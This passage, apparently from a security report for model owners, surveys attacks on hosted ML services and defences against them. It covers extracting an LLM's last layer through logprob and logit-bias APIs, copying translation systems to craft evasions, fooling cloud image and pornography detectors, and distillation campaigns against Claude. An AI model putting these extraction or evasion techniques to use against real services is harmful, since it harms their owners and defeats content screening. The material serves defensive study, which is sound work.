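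More recent work has still used small networks. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports label-only experiments on a fully connected network and on LeNet-5, a small image network from the 1990s. The tests on a network with 3,072 inputs were only partly black-box, and the running time was estimated using white-box access. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) tries to remove the assumption that the attacker knows the architecture.

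Some networks would take any attacker too long to copy exactly. Jagielski and colleagues construct a network with 3k neurons in a layer that takes a number of queries proportional to pᵏ to copy, where p is the number of values each feature can take. For 8-bit images, p is 256, so a layer of just 30 neurons (k = 10) requires around 10²⁴ queries. Part of the network's behaviour appears only in a tiny region of possible inputs, which an attacker is unlikely to hit. But this is a worst case designed to be hard to copy, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee the same protection.

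### Recovering one layer of a commercial language model

The methods for ReLU networks do not work on large language models. These models take in tokens (words or pieces of words), which an attacker can't change by tiny amounts, and contain components the methods can't handle. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) therefore works backwards from the output and recovers only the last layer.

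A language model summarises the text so far as a list of h numbers, where h is its hidden width. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix W to give a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than h. Models in the LLaMA family, for example, had 32,000 tokens and hidden widths between 4,096 and 8,192.

Suppose a tiny model has four tokens and a hidden width of two. The hidden lists (1, 1) and (2, −1) might produce the scores (1, 1, 2, 1) and (2, −1, 1, 5). The hidden list (3, 0) is the sum of the other two, so its scores must be the sum of theirs, (3, 0, 3, 6). The scores for any other prompt are also a combination of the first two score lists. An attacker who collects many lists of scores will therefore find only two that are independent. This number, the rank of the collected outputs, is the hidden width.

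In practice, rounding errors make every list look slightly independent of the others, so the researchers measured how much each new direction contributed (its singular value) and looked for a sharp drop. On Pythia-1.4B, a public model with a width of 2,048, the drop appeared once they had collected slightly more than 2,048 lists.

No commercial service they knew of returned a score for every token. OpenAI's API gave the logarithms of the top five probabilities, but it also let users add a bias B to chosen tokens to make them more likely. The researchers used this to lift four tokens at a time into the top five, next to a reference token R. If y is the log-probability the service returns and z is the hidden score, then for each lifted token i

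zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B.

Repeating this across the vocabulary recovers all the scores relative to R. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried the attack on five of its models. They found widths of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002. They also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish.

Researchers recovered the whole last layer of ada for $4 and of babbage for $12. The copies were not exact, because the models' answers reveal the layer's weight matrix only as multiplied by an unknown h-by-h matrix, where h is the model's hidden dimension. The researchers estimated that extracting the last layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost between $2,000 and $8,000, depending on the version, but did not extract it.

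The attack did not recover any earlier layer, and the researchers saw no obvious way to extend it. An attacker needs those layers to compute the gradient with respect to the input, so the last layer alone is not enough for a white-box evasion attack. The researchers saw no immediate practical consequences from the theft. Still, the attack combined two ordinary API features to recover parameters that OpenAI meant to keep secret. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs afterwards to block the attack or make it more expensive.

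### Copying translation services in order to fool them

In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) copied commercial translation systems and then used the copies for evasion. They sent English sentences to Google, Bing and Systran and trained their own models on the German translations that came back. They saw no scores and did not know the services' architectures or training data.

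The researchers used about 4.5 million sentences and estimated that collecting the data could cost as little as $10. The copies scored within 0.6 points of the originals on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. For Nepali to English, the copy of Google's system scored 22.0 against Google's 22.1, while the best public system scored 15.1.

Wallace and colleagues then used the gradients of their copies to choose which words to replace. In one example, changing "100°F" to "102°F" in a cry for help made Google's German translation give the temperature as 22°C. They tested two kinds of attack on 200 sentences. One changed the input so that a chosen word in the translation became its opposite. The other turned a sentence into apparent nonsense without changing its translation, which would let someone disguise a threat. The table shows what share of the attacks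 that worked on the copy also worked on the real service.

| Service | Word becomes its opposite | Nonsense keeps its translation |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 22.0% | 17.5% |
| Bing | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Systran | 23.0% | 11.0% |

To check whether copying had helped, the researchers prepared attacks on a model trained on public translations instead of Google's answers. These attacks worked on Google's model 8.8% of the time, about half as often as attacks prepared on the copy. In an experiment with the researchers' own models, attacks transferred from a copy to its original 38% of the time, compared with 11.5% between two models trained on different halves of the same data.

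Some attacks worked on almost any sentence. In 76 of 100 tests, one meaningless phrase made Bing leave the phrase and the text after it out of the translation. An attacker can find such a phrase once, using a copy of the model, and then reuse it.

### Large-scale copying for capability

Companies also copy models to obtain their skills, by training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. This is called distillation, and developers routinely do it with their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of distilling its model, Claude, without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

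These figures and attributions come from Anthropic itself, which says it identified the companies from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China publicly rejected claims of this kind and promised countermeasures if the United States used them as a pretext to contain Chinese developers. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* describes similar complaints from OpenAI and Google, and adds that the American companies are accused of training on other people's work without consent.

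According to Anthropic, the campaigns tried to copy Claude's abilities in reasoning, coding and using software tools, so in Jagielski's terms they aimed for skill at the task. Anthropic did not report that anyone had used the resulting models to prepare an evasion attack. By its count, the campaigns sent more than three times as many queries as Wallace and colleagues used to copy a translation service, but spread them over so many accounts that the average was under 700 per account. An owner who relies on a limit for each account should therefore also consider what many accounts could collect together.

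### Measuring how well a copy would serve an attacker

If a linear model accepts its d features directly and returns precise scores, the owner can skip the experiment and assume that any customer can copy it with d + 1 queries. The owner should have almost as little confidence that a small ReLU network with precise scores will resist copying. For larger models, the owner can extend the transfer check by training several copies with different query budgets and architectures.

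The owner should measure how often each copy agrees with the hidden model on ordinary inputs and on slightly altered ones, because agreement can vary with the choice of inputs. One of Tramèr's copies of a neural network, made with 1,112 queries, matched the original on 98.17% of test data but only 94.32% of inputs drawn at random from the whole range.

The owner should then compare each copy's transfer rate with that of a public model that has never seen the service's answers, as Wallace and colleagues did. The difference between the two rates measures how much the answers helped. If this difference is still growing at the largest query budget, a tighter limit should reduce the risk. If it levels off after a few hundred queries, an attacker can get most of the benefit within almost any limit that customers would accept.

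## What tests on real cloud services found

Researchers measured most of the query counts in the earlier sections on their own machines. A commercial service is harder to work with because it accepts only ordinary image files, resizes and compresses them in ways the attacker can't see, and may return only a few scores. The owner can also change the model at any time. Papernot's and Tramèr's teams attacked models on Amazon's and Google's servers, but they had trained those models themselves. Fewer studies have attacked models that companies built for their own customers.

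### Two skiers and a dog

In 2017, Google Cloud Vision, a service that labels pictures, returned scores for only a small and varying number of likely classes. This is a problem for an attacker who wants one particular wrong answer, because that class is usually missing from the list. Ilyas and colleagues solved this as they did in their label-only attack, by starting from a picture of the class they wanted. They described the attack in *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (labsix, 2017), a post on their research group's website, and believed it was the first of its kind on a commercial classifier. In their example, Google's service labelled a photograph of two skiers as a dog.

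Juuti, Atli and Asokan (2019) estimated in *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* that making the skier image took about 170 gradient steps and 20,000 queries. The attack could change each pixel value by up to ε = 0.10, or about 25 of the 255 brightness levels, twice the limit in most of the laboratory tests.

Juuti and colleagues then attacked the same photograph with the same target class and ε. Their method, PRISM, takes the gradient from about ten public models and uses queries only to check whether the service still gives the wrong answer. In May 2019 this took about 500 queries on average. They estimated the cost at about $0.60 per image, compared with $26 for the earlier attack.

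The service had become harder to fool in the meantime. In January 2019, PRISM had needed only about 400 queries with half the perturbation limit (ε = 0.05). By March, the original skier image no longer fooled the service.

PRISM also saved far fewer queries on Google's service than in the laboratory. On the four public models tested in the laboratory, combining PRISM with ordinary transfer attacks took 427 to 1,246 times fewer queries than the query-only attack. On Google's service, it took about 40 times fewer. The laboratory models were trained on the same public photographs as the substitutes, while Google trained its model on private data with different labels.

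The two demonstrations each used one photograph and one target class. They show that an attack on the service was possible and affordable, but not how often it would work on other photographs.

### Image detectors on five platforms

Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, tested many more images on services that websites use to screen uploads for pornography, violence or pictures of politicians. The services came from Amazon (AWS), Microsoft (Azure), Google, Baidu and Alibaba, though not every company offered all three kinds of detector.

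The researchers collected 100 images of each kind and attacked only those that a detector had correctly flagged. This left 95 pornographic images for Baidu, but only 30 violent ones for Google, whose detector had missed the other 70 without any attack.

They tried four kinds of attack:

- **Image processing:** add random noise, change the brightness, or convert the picture to greyscale or to pure black and white.
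- **Changed pixels:** alter up to 2,000 pixels, mostly in the part of the image that shows a person.
- **Local search:** change a few pixels at a time and keep the changes that lower the detector's score most.
- **Boundary search:** cover the person completely, then restore as many pixels as possible without setting off the detector.

The table gives the success rates against the pornography detectors. An attack succeeded only if it changed the detector's answer to "normal", not just to a milder warning.

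| Platform | Images attacked | Image processing | Changed pixels | Local search | Boundary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 54 | 100% | 91% | 54% | 80% |
| Google | 90 | 100% | 59% | Not tested | 78% |
| AWS | 84 | 100% | 50% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Baidu | 95 | 100% | 13% | 34% | 46% |
| Alibaba | 67 | 100% | 12% | 19% | 36% |

The researchers could keep increasing the noise or brightness until the attack worked, which makes the 100% figures less impressive. Techniques with a fixed strength did much worse on some detectors. For example, converting pictures to greyscale never fooled Baidu's pornography detector, though it fooled the company's violence detector 84% of the time.

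The two search attacks needed few queries. Across the detectors, the median number of queries ranged from 50 to 618 for local search and from 240 to 1,710 for boundary search. Successful attacks took at most 2,820 queries. Li and colleagues ran all their experiments within the free allowances that the companies gave new customers.

These attacks had no fixed limit (ε) on how much they could change a picture, and many of the altered pictures are visibly damaged. The damage matters little to someone who wants to post a banned picture, as long as viewers can still tell what it shows. But these success rates can't be compared with those of attacks that had to make changes too small to notice.

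The researchers also tested filters as a defence, applying them to the altered images before sending them to the services. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, removes isolated black and white dots. It cut the success rate of attacks that add such dots from 100% to 8% on AWS's pornography detector, but they still succeeded on every image on Azure's. The filter stopped local search because it erased the small changes the attack needed to measure. It reduced the success of boundary search, which makes larger changes, by only about 10%. Filters made the detectors somewhat less accurate.

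### When the attacker has to upload a file

Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström argue in *Do Not Overestimate Black-box Attacks* (2022, revised for a 2025 workshop) that laboratory tests exaggerate what query attacks can do. Researchers prefer to test on a local model because it can answer more than 100 queries a second for free. A cloud service typically takes half a second to two seconds per query and charges about $1 per thousand, so attacking 1,000 images with 1,000 queries each would cost $1,000.

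A local model also accepts inputs that a cloud service would not. Attack programs often change an image after it has been resized to fit the model. An outsider can't do this with a cloud service and has to change the original file, which the service then resizes. If the file is a JPEG, compression may remove some of the changes before the file reaches the service. Some programs also use colour values below 0 or above 255, which an image file can't contain. Wu and colleagues found shortcuts of this kind in several widely used attacks, including Square Attack, Bandits and SimBA, a simple method that tries random changes one after another.

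The researchers built their own image service, DeepAPI, to test attacks without these shortcuts. It hosts three well-known public networks. They used 1,000 photographs, one from each ImageNet class, with ε = 0.05 and a limit of 1,000 queries per image. Square Attack and Bandits succeeded significantly less often through the service than on local models. SimBA succeeded about 5% of the time in both settings and usually reached the query limit.

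The SimBA result is weak evidence about the effect of hosting, because SimBA already fails 95% of the time and can't get much worse. The fall for the other two attacks is better evidence. But these results come from DeepAPI, and Wu and colleagues report no separate test on a commercial service.

Resizing explains much of the fall. Suppose a service shrinks a picture from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 224 by 224 by keeping some pixels and discarding the rest. It keeps about one pixel in 21, so about 95% of single-pixel changes have no effect on the answer. Bandits estimates the gradient for every pixel and gets zero for most.

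An attacker who knows about this problem can partly avoid it by uploading a smaller picture. Li and colleagues reduced all their images to 224 by 224 pixels before the attack and saved them as PNG files, which keep every pixel unchanged.

### What unknown pre-processing costs an attacker

Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, measured how much an attacker loses by not knowing the pre-processing, and how much they regain by working it out. They ran label-only attacks on a public image network and compared how far the final images were from the originals in straight-line distance. In the worst cases, a single unknown pre-processing step made that distance about seven times as large.

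Simple geometry predicts the penalty for the kind of resizing described above. If an attacker changes N pixels by the same amount c, the straight-line size of the change is c√N. If only n of those pixels remain after resizing, the change that reaches the model has size c√n, so the attacker's change was √(N/n) times as large as necessary. Reducing 1,024² pixels to 224² gives a ratio of 1,024/224, or about 4.6.

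The measured penalty was almost the same. The table shows the average change that HopSkipJump needed to cause any wrong answer, first without knowledge of the pre-processing and then with the attack adapted to it. With no pre-processing, it needed an average change of 3.6. The last column gives the share of the attacker's loss that adapting the attack recovered.

| Pre-processing | Unknown | Known | Loss regained |
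|---|---|---|---|
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 | All |
| Shrink from 1,024 to 224, discarding pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 | 99% |
| Shrink from 1,024 to 224, blending pixels | 25.5 | 6.0 | 89% |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 | All |
| Compression by a neural network | 25.1 | 15.8 | 43% |

For cropping and resizing, the adapted attack first finds an adversarial example at the size the model uses, then calculates the smallest change to the full-sized picture that makes it shrink to that example. With JPEG compression, the informed attacker needed a smaller change than with no pre-processing.

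Sitawarin and colleagues conclude that their attacks work as well as they would without pre-processing. This is roughly true for most single steps in the table, but their results for several steps in a row are less favourable to the attacker. In one test, the service shrank the picture, cropped it and rounded its colours to 256 levels. An attacker who ignored these steps needed a change of 122.4 to get a chosen wrong class, and one who knew them needed 97.9. The same attack needed 19.1 without pre-processing, so knowing the steps removed about a quarter of the increase that pre-processing caused, compared with about half in two other combinations.

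The attacker also has to find out what the steps are. Sitawarin and colleagues do this by guessing and checking:

1. Find two images that differ by one brightness level in one pixel but get different labels. This takes about 40 queries.
2. Guess a pre-processing step, such as shrinking to 224 pixels.
3. Alter both images in a way that this step would completely undo.
4. Send the altered images. If the guess is right, the labels stay the same. If it is wrong, at least one label will probably change, because both images are so close to the boundary between classes.

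The tests used models that other people had published on Hugging Face, a model-hosting platform. Finding a common combination of resizing settings took about 49 queries on average, a crop took 52 and a JPEG setting took 70. When the size could be anything from 200 to 800 pixels, the average rose to 632 queries. That would cost 63 cents at $1 per thousand queries, and the attacker can use the result for every later image.

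An attacker who skips this stage can't make up for it with more queries. In the two tests that tracked progress, the change stopped shrinking after about 10,000 queries, and attacks that ignored the pre-processing never caught up with those that allowed for it. However, the method can only confirm steps the attacker thinks to try, so an unusual step should be harder to identify than a standard one.

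Pre-processing can also create weaknesses. An image-scaling attack uses a large picture that becomes a different picture when the service shrinks it. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* combines this with a label-only attack on the model and finds that most existing defences against image scaling are ineffective.

### Why the results differ

The table puts the tests on image services side by side. For Li and colleagues, it includes only the two search attacks.

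| Study | Target | Images | ε | Queries per image | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| labsix | Google Cloud Vision, chosen class | 1 | 0.10 | About 20,000 (estimate) | Succeeded |
| Juuti and colleagues | Google Cloud Vision, chosen class | 1 | 0.10 | About 500 | Succeeded |
| Li and colleagues | Detectors on four platforms | 300 before filtering | Not fixed | Medians from 50 to 1,710 | 19% to 100%, depending on the detector |
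| Wu and colleagues | DeepAPI, any wrong class | 1,000 | 0.05 | At most 1,000 | SimBA about 5%; Square Attack and Bandits worse than on local models |

The gap between 20,000 and 500 queries comes mainly from the method, since both attacks used the same photograph, target class and ε. The service changed between the two attacks, but it seems to have become harder to fool, which would make the real improvement larger than the gap in queries.

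Wu and colleagues' findings are consistent with the successes on Google's service. A single success can occur even when the success rate over 1,000 images is low, and Juuti and colleagues had twice the budget and help from public models. Visible changes and small images also contributed a lot to the high success rates in the five-platform study. Wu and colleagues tested attacks roughly as published, while Sitawarin and colleagues adapted theirs to the service. Wu's result is therefore best read as the protection against someone who downloads an attack program and runs it unchanged.

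Some of the variation comes from the targets. In the five-platform study, the same pixel attack fooled Azure's pornography detector 91% of the time and Alibaba's 12%. The image sets were not identical, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A detector's resistance can also depend on the subject. Baidu's detector resisted the pixel attack on 87% of pornographic images but only 12% of violent ones.

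Li and colleagues also compared Baidu's commercial classifier with public ones, using 100 pictures of animals. When they painted the backgrounds white, Baidu's classifier got 40% of the pictures wrong, Inception-v3 got 38% wrong and VGG16 got 80% wrong. When they only doubled the brightness of the backgrounds, Baidu's classifier made no mistakes, while the public networks got 25% to 53% wrong. An owner therefore can't estimate the risk to a service from published results on a public network or a competitor's service.

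### Gmail's file scanner

The Google Cloud Vision demonstrations are more than seven years old, but Zhao and colleagues' 2026 attacks on commercial vision-language models show that images prepared on public models can still fool live services. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues tested a different kind of service, with Google's permission and help from its engineers.

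Gmail checks attachments for malware. It uses a neural network called Magika to identify a file's type, then sends the file to the right specialist scanner. An attacker who fools Magika can get a malicious file sent to the wrong scanner, and so doesn't have to fool the right one.

Magika ran on Google's servers, but Google had also published it with the same parameters that Gmail used, so hosting hid nothing about this part of the system. Nasr and colleagues, with full knowledge of the model, could make it misidentify 90% of files in common formats by changing 13 bytes, without breaking the files. They also got a malicious PDF through Gmail's whole system in a demonstration between their own accounts, although they had to get round some other checks first.

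The researchers then measured how much secrecy would have helped. If Google had kept the published model's design but trained a separate, private copy, attacks prepared on one substitute model would have succeeded 35% of the time with ten changed bytes. Training more substitutes raised the success rate sharply, almost to that of an attack on the model itself. These attackers had Magika's public design and training code and could collect similar files, so a model with no related public model should be harder to attack.

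Google has since put a stronger defence into Gmail. A well-resourced attacker who changes 50 bytes succeeds against it only 20% of the time. Nasr and colleagues wanted the model to stop being the easiest part of the system to attack, and did not try to make it impossible to fool.

### What attackers do in practice

Nasr and colleagues say very few real attackers have used gradients to cause harm, and the usual explanation is that easier methods exist. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reported the phishing study mentioned in the first section, in which attackers had cropped, masked or blurred their pages. The study's 100 adversarial examples made up about 2% of the samples the detector had marked as uncertain.

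This sample can't show how common each method is, because it contains only pages that the detector couldn't classify with confidence. It would have missed a more sophisticated attack that made the detector classify a page as safe with high confidence. Still, the 100 pages show that some attackers rely on crude changes, and that these can be enough to confuse a commercial detector.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar point about systems that detect network intruders. Outsiders can't normally query these systems, and the paper argues that the most practical attacks are simple changes that need neither queries nor knowledge of the model. It also cites Apruzzese, who found no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector.

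People have also attacked face verification without knowing anything about the model. ID.me is an American company that checks people's identities, partly by comparing their faces with their documents. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, when US states were using the service to screen claims for unemployment benefits. People wore masks, used deepfakes, or held up pictures and videos of someone else. In a later case, US prosecutors said a man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the system as part of a $2.5 million fraud. The count of 80,000 includes only the attempts ID.me noticed, so it doesn't show how many others succeeded.

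These attackers don't need the gradient because they don't have to keep their changes small. In the toy model, an attacker limited to changing each feature by at most 0.15 had to get three signs right. An attacker who can blank out the input by setting every feature to zero gets a score of −1, and so the answer "negative", without knowing any of the weights. A phisher has to leave enough of the page to fool a victim, but can still cover the logo that a detector is likely to rely on.

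Phishers and fraudsters also don't need the service to return scores. A phisher knows a page worked when victims enter their passwords, and a fraudster knows an attempt worked when the benefits arrive. Keeping the weights on a server withholds nothing that either of them needs, so an owner should test the model with cropped, covered and blurred inputs as well as with small, calculated changes.

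## Choosing what the service returns

Query attacks and copying depend on what the service returns, unlike the cruder tricks of phishers and fraudsters, and more detailed answers make both easier. An owner can make these attacks harder by returning less, but honest customers then get less too.

The NCSC discusses this trade-off in its 2022 principles, under the heading "Minimise an adversary's knowledge". It accepts that detailed output helps users notice when a system is behaving unexpectedly, which matters most where mistakes do serious harm. But attackers use the same output to build attacks. The NCSC asks owners to consider whether a customer needs a confidence value to several decimal places. A simple classification may be enough, and the owner can keep the detailed scores for internal audit.

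### Five levels of detail

| What the service returns | What honest users lose | What attackers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for every class | Nothing | Nothing |
| Scores for the top few classes | The scores of unlikely classes | The score of a chosen wrong class, until it enters the list |
| Rounded scores | Very little | The visible effect of very small changes |
| Label only | Any measure of how sure the model is | Any sign of progress until the class changes |
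| A summary on a screen, with no API | The ability to connect the service to their own software | Easy automation |

Cutting the list to the top few classes mostly affects attackers who want one particular wrong class, because that class is usually missing from the list. Attackers who will accept any wrong class can still watch the top score fall. In a model with two classes, cutting the list hides nothing, because the two probabilities add up to one. Some honest users need the lower scores. A doctor may want to know that a model gives a dangerous disease a 4% chance, even when five harmless diseases are more likely.

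When a service returns only the label, customers can't set their own threshold. An insurer, for example, might want to approve claims that score above 0.9 and have someone read the rest. The owner can offer this by returning a third answer, "needs review". That gives attackers a second boundary to search for, but it tells them much less than a score would. In 2018 tests by Ilyas and colleagues, an attacker trying to make the model output a chosen class needed about 234 times as many queries without scores as with them. The NCSC warns that some attacks work from the label alone, though it considers them technically harder.

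For the last row of the table, the NCSC suggests showing results on a dashboard and restricting programmatic access, which it expects to make an attacker's task much harder. Few people would upload 10,000 pictures by hand, but a script can operate a web page, and a transfer attack may need only one upload. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* misled GPT-5 with altered images uploaded through its ordinary web page.

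The NCSC also suggests showing charts instead of raw values to users who need some insight but whom the owner doesn't fully trust. A chart is easy to read at a glance, but it may reveal more precise scores than it appears to. On a bar 200 pixels tall, each pixel represents half a percentage point, so anyone who measures the bar gets a finer score than one rounded to a single decimal place, such as 0.9. If the customer's browser draws the chart, it may also have received the exact numbers. The owner should therefore round the scores on the server before the chart is drawn.

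### More detail for some users

Different users need different output. The NCSC distinguishes an ordinary user who sends queries, an engineer who services the system and an administrator who diagnoses errors. The owner can set the level of detail by role (role-based access control) or by other facts about the user and the request (attribute-based access control). The NCSC suggests reserving the most precise output for trusted maintainers and developers. If a less trusted user needs actual values, it suggests returning those values with lower accuracy or at a slower rate.

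A bank that checks photographed documents could tell applicants only that it has accepted a document or needs a new photograph. Branch staff could see which check failed, and engineers could see the scores. A login that gives access to full scores then becomes worth stealing, so the bank should issue few of them and log how each one is used.

### Why rounding is weak

Suppose the service that hosts the toy model rounds its probabilities to one decimal place. The attacker sends the same four inputs as in the earlier copying attack and again converts the answers to log-odds.

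| Input | Exact probability | Returned | Log-odds of returned value | Recovered | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.269 | 0.3 | −0.85 | b = −0.85 | −1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.378 | 0.4 | −0.41 | w₁ = 0.44 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.119 | 0.1 | −2.20 | w₂ = −1.35 | −1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.731 | 0.7 | 0.85 | w₃ = 1.69 | 2 |

The sizes of the copy's weights are wrong by 12% to 35%, but every sign is right. The gradient-sign attack uses only the signs, so it produces the same input as before, (0.85, 1.15, 0.85), and the hidden model misclassifies it. The attack works even though the copy is so rough that it labels the original input, (1, 1, 1), "negative" when the hidden model labels it "positive".

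Rounding hides the effect of very small changes. At (1, 1, 1) the probability is 0.622, and raising the first feature by 0.01 adds only about 0.001, so the service returns 0.6 both times. The attacker can get round this by raising the third feature to 1.06, where the probability just passes 0.65 and the service returns 0.7. From there, lowering the first feature by 0.01 brings the answer back to 0.6, and so does raising the second or lowering the third, so the attacker learns whether each feature raises or lowers the probability.

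HopSkipJump uses the boundary between classes in the same way. A label-only service with two classes has one such boundary. Rounding scores to one decimal place creates ten, at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, and the attacker can use whichever is nearest.

Rounding is a bigger obstacle when the model is very confident. If a network gives the right class a probability of 0.9999, the service may keep returning 1.0 as the attacker makes many small changes to the input. A class with a probability of 0.0006%, like the grand piano in the ZOO experiment, shows up as zero. Attackers may then have to use label-only methods. Some methods for copying a model exactly need scores with 64-bit precision, and rounding blocks these too.

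Rounding is worth doing because customers lose so little, but an owner shouldn't rely on it. If customers only sort results into low, medium and high risk, the service can return just those labels. Attackers then see the result change only when the score crosses one of the two boundaries between them.

### Random and misleading scores

The service can also add random noise to the scores. Biggio and Roli trace randomised output to a 2008 proposal and class it as "security by obscurity", a group of defences that hide information from attackers. The group also includes denying access to the classifier itself, as remote hosting does.

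Attackers can remove noise by averaging. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation (typical size) of s. The attacker raises and lowers one feature by h, as in the method of finite differences, and repeats the pair of queries n times. The true difference between the two scores is 2hw, where w is the feature's weight, while the noise in the average difference is √2·s/√n. For the true difference to be k times the noise, the attacker needs

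n = k²s² / (2h²w²) pairs of queries.

The first weight of the toy model is w = 0.5. With noise of 0.5, a step of 0.1 and k = 2, the attacker needs 200 pairs of queries, or 400 queries in total, to get the sign right about 98% of the time. Without noise, two queries would be enough. If the attacker can use a step of 1, two pairs are enough even with the noise. The number of queries needed quadruples when the noise doubles and falls to a quarter when the step doubles.

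Noise of this size would also be a nuisance to customers. The true score of (1, 1, 1) is 0.5, so about 16% of the time the noisy score would be negative and suggest the wrong class. The owner could avoid this by returning a label based on the true score and adding noise only to the returned score. Attackers could then ignore the scores and use a label-only attack, so the noise would protect the model no better than withholding the scores.

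An attacker can average out the noise without repeating a query, so the owner can't prevent this by always giving the same noisy answer to the same input. The attacker can send different inputs, with each feature randomly set to +1 or −1, and fit a linear model to the answers. The error in each recovered weight is about s/√n, where n is now the number of inputs. In a larger linear model, 100 different inputs and noise of 0.5 would give each weight to within about 0.05. The toy model has only eight such inputs, but the attacker could use other values for the features.

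Noise did much better in the PubDef experiments, where it kept accuracy under Square Attack at 79.8%, though it lowered accuracy on normal images. But the attack was limited to 1,000 queries per image. An attacker who sent each query 25 times and averaged the answers would cut independent noise to a fifth, but could then try only 40 different queries. This defence therefore depends on a firm limit on queries.

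Earlier attacks show that averaging is practical when attackers can make enough queries. The label-only attacks by Ilyas and colleagues and by Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues both combined many unreliable answers into a reliable one. The randomness came from the attackers' own changes to the input, but averaging removes a defender's independent noise in the same way.

The owner could also distort the scores deliberately. If the distortion keeps them in the same order, Square Attack works as before, because it only checks whether a change to the input moved the score in the attacker's favour. If the order changes, customers can no longer use the scores to decide which cases are most urgent.

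In 2017, Biggio and Roli considered it an open question whether, and how far, randomisation makes it harder to train a good substitute model or to carry out a hill-climbing attack, which changes an input repeatedly to raise its score. They were cautious because attackers had already used substitutes to get round gradient masking, an earlier attempt to hide the gradient. The PubDef result suggests that noise can hold off hill-climbing when queries are limited. Głuch and Urbanke proved a guarantee for a randomised defence, but it is too weak to mean much for photographs. The linear example shows that noise can delay the training of a substitute without preventing it. None of these results settles the question for deep networks.

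### What explanations give away

Someone whose application fails will want to know why, and may have a legal right to an answer. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind certain fully automated decisions. A good explanation tells the applicant what affected the result, and attackers want the same information.

Some explanations list how much each feature contributed. In a linear model, a feature's contribution is its value multiplied by its weight. For the input (1, 1, 1), the toy service would report contributions of 0.5, −1 and 2, which are the weights themselves. This one explanation reveals as much about the weights as four exact scores. For image models, a common explanation is a heatmap of the pixels that mattered most, which some methods calculate directly from the gradient. Even a heatmap that leaves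 out the signs shows attackers where to concentrate their changes.

Counterfactual explanations describe a small change to the input, such as a slightly higher income, that would have produced a different result. For (1, 1, 1), the nearest point on the toy model's boundary in straight-line distance is about (0.952, 1.095, 0.810). The changes of −0.048, +0.095 and −0.190 are proportional to the weights, with the signs reversed. HopSkipJump uses most of its queries to find the boundary and estimate this direction, and a service that returned the nearest point would provide both in one answer.

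The owner can limit the leak by explaining only real decisions about identified people, and by giving the main reasons in words instead of numbers. Even a reason in words, such as "Your income was too low", reveals the sign of a weight, and the attacker of the toy model needed only three signs.

Telling a loan applicant which features count matters more if the applicant can fake them. Biggio and Roli argue that features should be hard to manipulate as well as useful for telling classes apart. If a lender confirms incomes with employers, an applicant gains little by knowing that income counts. Nobody can similarly confirm the correct value of a pixel, so an image service should be more careful about returning heatmaps than a lender needs to be about giving reasons.

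### Token probabilities

A language model's scores are the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens. Developers use them to judge how sure the model is or to compare possible answers. But if a model screens posts by replying "allow" or "block", an attacker can use the probability of "allow" to guide an attack, as they would use a classifier's score.

OpenAI and Google restricted their APIs after a 2024 attack used token probabilities and a bias setting to recover the last layer of a production model. If they had hidden the probabilities but kept the bias setting, the attack would still have worked, only more slowly.

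The four-token model from the copying example shows why. One prompt gave the scores (1, 1, 2, 1), so a service that returns only the most likely token would return the third. If the attacker adds a bias to the first token, the output stays the same until the bias passes 1, when the service returns the first token instead. That threshold equals the gap between the two tokens' scores.

If the attacker starts with a range ten units wide, halving it ten times finds each gap between scores to within about 0.01. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, finding every score this way takes about 320,000 queries, compared with about 8,000 when the service returns the top five probabilities. The owner can prevent this by letting users ban tokens but not adjust their scores, which reveals only the order of the tokens. The owner could instead keep both score adjustments and reported probabilities, but calculate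 the probabilities before applying the adjustments, so that users can't lift hidden tokens into the list.

### Withholding the reasoning

Many newer language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that this reasoning can contain information the final answer leaves out, which makes it especially valuable for training another model. To protect the full text, OpenAI normally shows users only the final answer, a summary of the reasoning and the model's use of tools. This also means that honest users can't check each step and developers have less detail that could help them trace a mistake.

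Returning the model's full reasoning could also help attackers evade it. If a phishing detector wrote that the logo on a page looked wrong, a phisher would know to cover the logo.

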